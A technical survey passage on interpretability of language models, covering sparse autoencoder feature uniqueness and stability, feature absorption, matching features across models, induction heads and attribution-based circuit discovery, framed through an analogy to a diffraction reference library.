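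The directions must also be distinct enough. For some fixed γ above zero, every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries has to satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

The number 2K comes from comparing two descriptions, z and z′, of the same activation. If each uses K features and Az = Az′, their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and A maps it to zero. Under the condition, the difference must then be zero, so each activation has only one such description. Random directions meet the condition with high probability when there are enough dimensions.

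The last requirement, richness, is that every possible set of K features occurs, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all. Given these conditions, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that no dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can use fewer than K features per input. Such a dictionary with the same M and K must be the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. One with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K features for one input. If K is 50, removing even one direction raises the maximum to 100 or more.

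The proof for two dictionaries of equal size shows how the richness is used. Any K atomic directions span a K-dimensional space. Finitely many lower-dimensional spaces cannot cover it, so some K directions in the competing dictionary must span exactly the same space. If two sets of K atomic features share only one feature, their spaces meet in a single line, the direction of that feature. The matching spaces in the competing dictionary meet in the same line, so the competing dictionary must contain that direction too.

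Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also checked their theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the doubt is whether the conditions hold. With 100,000 features and K = 50, the richness condition requires all 10¹⁸⁵ combinations to occur, including many that no text would ever contain. No finite collection of texts can satisfy it when K is 2 or more, because one could draw a separate line through each activation. The theorem also does not cover dictionaries with more than M directions, and nobody knows M for a real model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the assumption that f(x) = Az(x).

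### What an undersized dictionary can recover

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature, and they reproduce activations only approximately. The second main result, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. For a dictionary with m directions, the tail mass is

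T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + … + p₍M₎

A well-trained dictionary of size m recovers feature i's direction and the inputs on which the feature is active whenever pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where the constant C does not depend on m or M. The tail T(m) shrinks as m grows, so a larger dictionary recovers the same features and also rarer ones.

The intuition behind the theorem comes from vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could invent a single word for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for trees and pavements are more efficient. This works only if the two sometimes occur apart, so the theorem requires that, for any two features, each is absent from a minimum share of the inputs where the other is present. The features' strengths must also vary, the dictionary must use the right K, and its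 error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

If pᵢ falls off as 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only as the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling m doubles that number. In simulations with known random directions, trained SAEs recovered far more features than guaranteed.

Even a weak form of the principle would help a library. Different SAEs trained on the same model should agree on the common features and disagree mostly on the rare ones. Similarly, mineral analysis programs reliably find the main phases but miss the trace ones.

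### Tests on two embedding models

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 directions, on vectors from about 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and they allowed each direction only one match. The Gemini vectors have 3,072 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance alone would produce essentially no matches.

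The theory predicts that the features of a small SAE reappear in every larger one. In the SAE with 4,096 directions, 72.6% of the directions had a match in all five larger SAEs for Gemini, and 69.4% did for Nemotron. When the researchers compared the features' strengths across texts instead of their directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

A second test compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, such as collections with and without Wikipedia material. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which takes its directions from the covariance. Most pairs of collections shared 0% of their PCA directions, and no pair shared more than 15%.

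The baseline is directly relevant to the diffraction proposal because it compares directions from an average with directions from single inputs. The directions from averages depended heavily on the choice of text, which would rule them out for a library. But PCA is a weak baseline. Its directions must be perpendicular, and when two of them have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both. The test therefore shows an advantage for sparsity without showing that the SAE directions are atomic.

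The theory also predicts that a large enough SAE will contain both broad features and their special cases. The researchers tested this on labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, looking for the single SAE feature that best picked out each category. At every level of the hierarchies, the SAEs that recovered categories best on average had 65,536 or 131,072 directions.

Embedding models are a favourable case because their training rewards vectors that represent what a text is about, whereas an activation inside a language model must also help predict the next token. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg name residual streams as a natural next step.

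### Different seeds, different features

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

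By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no partner in any of the others. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

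Peng, Kleinberg and Garg repeated the seed comparison on their Gemini SAEs, using only the decoder directions. The results are below, with those for larger SAEs.

| Directions in the SAE | Gemini: matched with another seed | Gemini: matched in every larger SAE | Nemotron: matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

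The widely quoted 70% therefore applies to a fairly small SAE. At 32,768 directions, about the size of many published dictionaries, nearly half of the directions depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger SAEs have less in common across seeds. The two studies differ mainly in whether they emphasise finding a stable core or a complete list.

The recovery principle can explain part of the instability, because it does not guarantee that rare features are recovered. Consistent with this, common features were much more likely to persist in the larger Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. But frequency does not explain all of it. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that were active more often than those shared by all nine SAEs. They attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima. The theorem assumes a dictionary whose error is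 close to the best possible, so it does not cover a training run that stops at a worse optimum.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%. Longer training, even with 10 billion tokens, reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

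Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly compensates for the unstable features being less active. Unstable features were more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. A library restricted to stable features would therefore lose less than the percentages alone suggest.

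Many of the unstable directions span a space that is similar from one seed to the next, although the directions within it differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in one plane can be added together, with weights that are not all zero, to give zero, which violates the condition ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not apply to such features, and there may be no single right answer.

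The plane is an extreme case, however. In GPT-2, the effective rank of the unstable directions was 59% to 65% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. So the unstable features share a space that is only somewhat smaller. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

The strongest reason to test for stability comes from a control with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, and few of the features reappeared across seeds. Automatic labelling still gave many of the features convincing descriptions. If a library included every feature with a plausible label, it could therefore fill with entries that correspond to nothing the network has learned.

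Good reconstruction is also an unreliable guide to whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, even 5 million activations gave reconstructions close to those of the reference. But only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference with 5 million activations, and 29% with 50 million. An SAE can therefore have a low reconstruction error and an almost entirely different list of features, much as several combinations of phases can fit one powder pattern.

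One practical remedy resembles the curation of the Powder Diffraction File. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these features explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs for each layer.

### The same dictionary with different strengths

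Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders that use the same directions can reach the same accuracy while selecting different features for the same input. For example, a dictionary might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). With k = 2, an encoder can represent the activation (1, 1) by the first two directions with strength 1 each, or by the third alone with strength 1.41. The features a researcher finds for this activation would then depend on which encoder they used.

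The condition on 2K features in the atomic theory rules this out, but trained SAEs may not satisfy it. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because strengths cannot be negative, so the SAE needs a separate direction for each sign. Two opposite directions add to zero, so such a pair breaks the condition. Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the k readings with the largest absolute values and allowing negative strengths.

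They also propose a weaker condition that a researcher can measure. The directions have to be distinct only for the combinations of features that the SAE uses on any two inputs. If this condition holds, the reconstruction is good, and the combinations are varied enough, then the feature strengths are nearly unique for the distribution of text those inputs come from. Their modified SAEs were more stable than the standard TopK version and had lower reconstruction error. A library of SAE features could report how well each dictionary meets the condition, as a diffraction database grades the quality of its patterns.

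### Splitting and absorption

Features also change with the size of the SAE. A small SAE may have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting is fairly harmless if the new features are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome case, in which a feature that seems to represent a general property does not activate on some inputs with that property.

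In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and it was about five times as strong as the general feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Deleting the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Deleting everything in it except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

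The sparsity penalty causes an SAE to merge a feature with another that always accompanies it. Let a and b be perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and the word "short", each present with strength 1. An SAE that represents them separately uses two features, with a total strength of 2. An SAE that uses the single direction (a + b)/√2 needs one feature of strength 1.41 and rebuilds the activation equally well. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser. Since "short" always begins with S, the training text contains no example of the word that the merged direction would reconstruct less well.

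Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred of them. This is worse for a library than a missing entry, because a match with the feature for S would be fairly good evidence that a word starts with S, but the absence of a match would be little evidence that it doesn't.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg attribute both effects to "molecules", their term for mixtures of atomic features. Suppose there are atomic features for pets, cats and dogs, and every cat or dog also activates the pet feature. An SAE with room for one direction learns mostly the pet direction, with some cat and dog mixed in, and uses it for both animals. With room for two, it learns pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, and no feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn pet, cat and dog separately. The general feature should therefore disappear at intermediate sizes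 and return in larger SAEs.

They found examples of this in the Gemini SAEs. In the smallest, the best feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 directions, it was active on only 24% of them, and a separate feature covered most of the rest. In the largest SAE, the general feature was again active on most words beginning with "ab" (95%).

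However, the largest SAEs could also use 128 features per input, while the smaller ones could use only 32. When the researchers gave every SAE 128, the dip disappeared, which suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few features per input rather than from the size of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing the size or the sparsity is enough to cure absorption. The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions. In their artificial example, every active feature has the same strength, so one merged direction can always replace two. The recovery theorem for hierarchies assumes that the strengths of the general and the specific feature vary separately, so a single direction cannot reproduce both.

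Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more features per input also made TopK SAEs less stable across seeds, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 directions, raising the number of features per input from 32 to 128 lowered the share of directions that persisted in all larger SAEs from 72.6% to 58.7%. The right setting depends on K, which nobody can observe directly.

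Even in the ideal case, a hierarchy of features leaves some directions ambiguous. If a specific feature never occurs without the general one, an SAE can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and compensate by increasing the general feature's strength. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the set of inputs on which each feature is active. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees only these sets, not the directions. A library that compared features by the texts that activate them would be safer than one that compared their vectors.

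### Features that are not single directions

Some properties do not seem to fit a single direction. For example, when researchers plot a model's representations of the days of the year in two dimensions, the points often form a ring. Critics of the assumption that features are directions cite such shapes as counterexamples.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reply that a ring can arise from ordinary features that are active on some of the same inputs. They took the embeddings of all 366 dates and kept only the strengths of twelve SAE features related to months. A plot of these strengths also formed a ring, without using the features' directions. The strengths of eight features related to colour similarly reproduced the arrangement of 374 colours.

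The examples show that the theory can accommodate a ring, but not that the twelve features are the ring's true parts. The researchers chose the features by inspecting them. Months also provide natural places to divide the year, since each date in the test contained the name of its month. A smoothly varying property has no such boundaries, and Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. If nothing in the data fixes the boundaries between patches, SAEs with different seeds could cover the same surface in different ways. For these properties, the better library entry might be the whole surface or the space that contains it.

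### Matching features between models

A shared library needs features that recur in different models. Their directions cannot be compared between models, because two models may have different numbers of dimensions, and their axes are unrelated even when the numbers are equal. Researchers therefore compare features by when they are active.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) addresses the same difficulty between layers of one model. Its method describes each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by strength. To compare two features, it looks up the activations for those tokens in a common layer and calculates how far the first feature's weighted points would have to move to coincide with the second's. This matched features more accurately than comparing decoder directions, especially between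 distant layers. Applying the method to two models would require a common space and a way to align tokens, because different models divide text differently.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg avoided the problem of tokens because their two embedding models give each text a single vector. They compared the models' 131,072-feature SAEs on 89 million shared texts. About 11,000 features (8%) had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other model, and about 27,000 had a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, a group of flowering plants. Such specific matches are unlikely to be due to chance, but 8% of the features would make a small library. Some of the shortfall must come from the SAEs rather than the models, because two SAEs of this kind can differ a lot even when trained on the same model.

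The alternative is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. They divided each text into stretches that end at the same point for all four models and recorded each model's activation at that point. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of features. In half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which features are active, and in the other half one randomly chosen model determines this for all four. The decoders are trained to reconstruct each model's activation both from its own feature strengths and from those of every other model.

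The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average when each model selected its own features, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. A shared feature's strengths in different models were 1.8 times as strongly correlated as those of features matched between separate SAEs. The researchers could also add a new model by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder and a decoder for that model, while keeping the existing feature descriptions.

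*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result using a different design. Small adapters first translate each model's activations into a common space, and a single SAE then selects 32 of 32,768 features. For the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 features, an overlap of about 0.6 (the number of shared features divided by the number selected for either model). Random, independent selections would share 0.03 features on average. The overlap was equally high for OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE.

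A dictionary of this kind is the closest thing networks have so far to a reference library. Each entry has a number, a description and a characteristic pattern of activity over texts, and each model has its own direction for it. The encoder or adapter plays the role of Bragg's law, which converts angles into spacings that any laboratory can use. But Bragg's law comes from physics and needs only the wavelength, whereas researchers have to fit an encoder to each new model, and the fitting itself can create agreement.

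The training objective in *SharedSAE* explicitly rewards the models for rebuilding one another's activations, so some of the agreement between them could come from the objective itself. Ognev and colleagues reduce this concern by testing each model on its own, and they claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they studied. The random-weight control from the work on seeds would be a useful addition. If an untrained network could be attached to the frozen dictionary almost as well as a trained one, a successful match would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

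## Recognising known circuits by their signatures

Circuits can serve as library entries only if they recur across models and differ enough that a match identifies a single circuit. The best candidate is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Several studies have found induction heads in every language model they examined, and researchers can identify these heads with a simple score.

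### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later repeats "Ada". The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Quill" holds a record that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", the other head, called the induction head, matches the current token against these records, attends to "Quill" and makes it more likely as the next word.

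The rule works for any two tokens, so researchers can test it on random ones, which a model can't predict from grammar or memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated random sequence. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The second is copying, in which the head's output makes the model more likely to predict the attended token.

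The usual score measures prefix matching alone. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, calculate it from 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀:

S = (1/50) Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of the head's attention at the second copy of token i that goes to the token after the first copy. The score is averaged over 1,000 sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models.

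The number of induction heads depends on the definition. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone and finds that about 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads (roughly 30) score at least 0.3. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both criteria to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requires a head to be in the top 5% on each. About 51 heads pass each threshold by construction, but only 7 pass both, compared with the two or three expected if the properties were unrelated.

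Different methods can also assign conflicting labels within one model. Earlier researchers named four induction heads in GPT-2 small while analysing one task. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revised the list using detection scores and the ten highest-ranked heads, and kept only two of the four. The other two may rank below the top ten, since *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) counts 16 induction heads in the same model.

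### What a high score says about a head's role

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones. They had causal evidence for small models and mainly correlations for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and also measured few-shot accuracy, or how well a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

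Researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by the examples in the prompt. They tested for function-vector heads with an intervention. They shuffled the answers in the prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens, at least in models above 345 million parameters. Function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and this correlation between the two scores had misled earlier work. Some function-vector heads start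 training as induction heads and later lose the attention pattern, so a match that is correct partway through training can be wrong by the end.

The importance of induction heads also varies with the task and the design of the model. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy on artificial token sequences to chance. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models built by duplicating layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary model of the same depth.

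A signature can grow without the mechanism becoming more important. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of some models. At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers in these models, and there were slightly more of them. But removing the strongest induction heads from the 0.5-billion-parameter models trained with the exercises lowered scores on simple few-shot tasks by only 8% to 13%, compared with 15% after ordinary training. The drop was also smaller with the exercises at 0.13 billion parameters, but those results seem very noisy, since removing random heads from the ordinarily trained model raised its score by 17%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created redundant copies of the mechanism, so losing a few mattered less.

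### Other types of head

Attention patterns can identify several other types of head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses six tests, which are easiest to compare on the text "A B … A" when the model is processing the second A.

| Type of head | Where it attends from the second A |
|---|---|
| Induction | To B |
| Duplicate-token | To the first A |
| Previous-token | To the token just before the second A |
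| First-token | To the first token of the whole text |
| Self | To the second A itself |
| Local | To the tokens two to five places back |

Xu divides the attention a head gives the target token by the attention it would give that token if it attended to all tokens equally. A head becomes a candidate for the induction circuit if this ratio is at least 50, which in a text of 256 tokens means giving the target about 20% of its attention. Xu then removes the candidates and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers. In every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, an induction circuit of three to six heads passed this test. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, because they predicted the right token on only 1% to 5% of the test sequences even before any heads were removed.

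First-token heads complicate the search because they are common. In some models, at least 70% of heads attend to the first token strongly enough to count as first-token heads, and some of these also perform induction. Labelling each head only by its strongest pattern would hide the induction, much as the peaks of a major phase can obscure those of a minor one. Xu therefore tests every head separately for each pattern.

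A head's position is no use as a signature across models. Xu trained six small models that differed only in their random seed, and all learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Each used a different set of heads. In one model, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others in that layer had no effect. In a second model, the heads that stood out were in the last two layers. Removing the heads at those positions from the first model changed almost nothing. A library entry therefore has to be a test that researchers can run on any model. Positions can be stable within one model, though. The same five heads of a GPT-2-style model passed the induction test before and after further training on a different collection of web text.

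Researchers have also published tests for heads with other roles. *The Anxiety of Influence* identifies three heads in GPT-2 small that respond to whether the current token has appeared before. None of them is among the model's 16 induction heads or 11 previous-token heads, so the tests can distinguish these types. They leave 114 of the model's 144 heads unlabelled. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes copy-suppression heads, which make a repeated token less likely, and retrieval heads, which find relevant information in the context. In earlier work it cites, masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads reduced performance by up to half on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning.

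Heads with the same role can have different attention patterns. *HeadMem* (2026) detected retrieval heads in three model families. As a group, those in Llama and Mistral attend to the token after a match, like induction heads, but those in Qwen2.5 attend to the matching token itself, like duplicate-token heads. A head's score can also depend on the kind of input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ranks heads separately on speech and on text, and treats those that score highly on only one as separate groups.

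### Finding whole circuits by attribution

Most behaviours have no ready-made attention test, so researchers usually look for the components that affect the answer. The direct method is patching, which uses two inputs that differ only in the relevant information, such as two sums with different numbers. While the model runs on one input, the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the other input and measures how the model's answer changes. Each component needs a separate run.

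Attribution methods estimate all these effects at once. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the basic formula for the score of component c:

score(c) = [a_c(x′) − a_c(x)] · ∂L/∂a_c

Here a_c(x) and a_c(x′) are the component's activations on the original and altered inputs, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∂L/∂a_c measures how fast L changes as the activation changes, so the product estimates the effect of the replacement.

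The estimate fails when a component's activation is so high that small changes to it no longer affect L. Suppose L rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, replacing it lowers L by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at five such points, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1.

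Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the product but changes how the gradient passes back through the network, for example by treating each head's attention pattern as fixed. EAP-IG and RelP are therefore two methods for measuring the same thing.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani used both methods to test whether circuits recur across examples of a task and differ between tasks. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, a question about the colour of an object described in the prompt, easy school science questions, hard school science questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model completes a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name, in this case "Frodo". They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

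For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They then repeated this with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

Reuse measures consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If each example's top 10% were chosen at random, almost nothing would appear in half of the examples, and reuse would be close to zero.

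Necessity was measured by removing a task's circuit and comparing the model's accuracy on 200 new examples with its accuracy after removing a random set of components of the same size and composition. The difference was expressed as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed, averaged over the other five tasks. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is 1 point.

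| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits are consistent but hardly specific. Almost all of the 5.4-point gap for RelP comes from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points, while the gaps for the other three models are close to zero. Neuron-level circuits are specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of setting them to zero.

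The number of MLP blocks explains much of the component-level result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is a set of 24. EAP-IG fills nearly all of the 24 places with MLP blocks, whatever the task, so the circuits are bound to overlap heavily both within a task and across tasks. As library entries, they would be of little use for telling tasks apart, like a reference diffraction pattern that matches almost every rock.

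In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks' circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens in every task. The shared components may therefore do work that every task needs. Only the addition circuit showed specificity to its task. When the researchers removed only the components that appeared in every addition example but not in every example of the other task, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

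In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) behaved much like neurons, even though they are meant to represent single properties. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, with much of the difference coming from addition, where feature reuse was 41%. The specificity gaps were nearly equal. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller, which would make them easier to inspect and store.

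The parts of a circuit that recur across examples may not be the ones that produce the answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, removing the 256 recurring features left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the example. A library of only recurring features would therefore identify the kind of sentence but not the computation that selects the name.

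These results cover short answers from fairly small models. Larger models might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct, but nobody has tested this at the scale of current leading models.

### The signature depends on the instrument

The two attribution methods often disagree about which components matter. In Li and Subramani's tests, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit). Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. With 24 components in each circuit, these overlaps correspond to about 9 and 17 shared components, respectively.

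Attribution scores have no equivalent of Bragg's law to put them on a common scale. RelP and EAP-IG scores for the same components have an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so a researcher who measured a circuit with RelP and searched a library made with EAP-IG could easily retrieve the wrong task. A circuit library would have to record the method, unit of analysis and cutoffs for every entry, and researchers should compare only measurements made in the same way.

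Neuron-level circuits found by the two methods have an overlap of 0.16, so using finer units doesn't solve the problem. The methods agree much better on specificity, as both find that neuron-level circuits matter more to their own task than to others. Two largely different sets of neurons can both matter to a task if it depends on more neurons than either method selects. The effect of removing a circuit may therefore be a more reproducible signature than the list of its parts.

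### Why a match needs an intervention

Activation statistics cannot establish a circuit, because a network can represent a variable without using it. Suppose two networks each store the same number twice, as a and b. The first network outputs a, and the second outputs b. Since a and b are always equal, both networks have the same activations and outputs, and therefore the same statistics. Setting a to zero distinguishes them, because it changes only the first network's output.

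Two mechanisms in a real network can be as hard to tell apart as isostructural phases if their averages are similar, even if the mechanisms are not exact copies. Interventions can distinguish them, and researchers found the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B using only interventions.

Observation can nevertheless get surprisingly far. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, infer circuits from recorded activations by predicting each component's activation from those that the network computes earlier. They choose the matrix of connections A that minimises

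‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X contains the activations, with one row per component and one column per input. The second term sets weak connections to zero, and the remaining connections form the proposed circuit. The expression depends on the data only through XXᵀ, which contains the sums of products for every pair of components. A published table of these sums for several layers would therefore be enough to run the method.

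Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 small transformers whose true circuits are known. The circuits it found had 3.16 wrong or missing connections on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, and took a third of the time to find. This is good evidence that statistics relating different layers can recover much of a circuit's structure when the network is simple.

On GPT-2 small, the method also found false links. For example, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two kinds of words often occur in the same sentences. The researchers could tell this link was false because it made no sense, but they might have missed a more plausible one. The method would not show which of the two copies, a or b, the output depends on.

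### Using matches to narrow the search

Matching a known signature can save work even though it doesn't prove that the circuit is there. Testing every head in a large model by intervention takes a lot of work, partly because some heads can compensate when others are removed, so researchers may have to remove several together. In Xu's test of five models, keeping only the heads with at least twice the attention expected by chance left a shortlist of 21% to 38% of the total.

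Activation statistics can also help find circuits before anyone has chosen a behaviour to study. Xu ranked the heads of a 124-million-parameter model by the effective rank of their outputs, summed over training. Removing six of the highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy on repeated sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing other heads from the same layers reduced it only to 10.6%. Removing the six one at a time showed which mattered most. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points for each of the three induction heads, but by at most 1 point for each of the three previous-token heads. In models with about a billion parameters, general-purpose heads dominated the top of this ranking, so Xu had to add the attention tests to find the induction circuit.

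Searching for known parts is more useful if circuits share them. Cao and colleagues, whose method matches SAE features by the tokens that activate them, looked for parts that recur across feature circuits. They used attribution to find many circuits for similar tasks, then grouped the features of each circuit by meaning. They treated features that were repeatedly grouped together as a module. For prompts that continue a numbered sequence, they found one module that detects opening brackets and another made up of induction features. One of these induction features is active on "03" when "02" appeared earlier.

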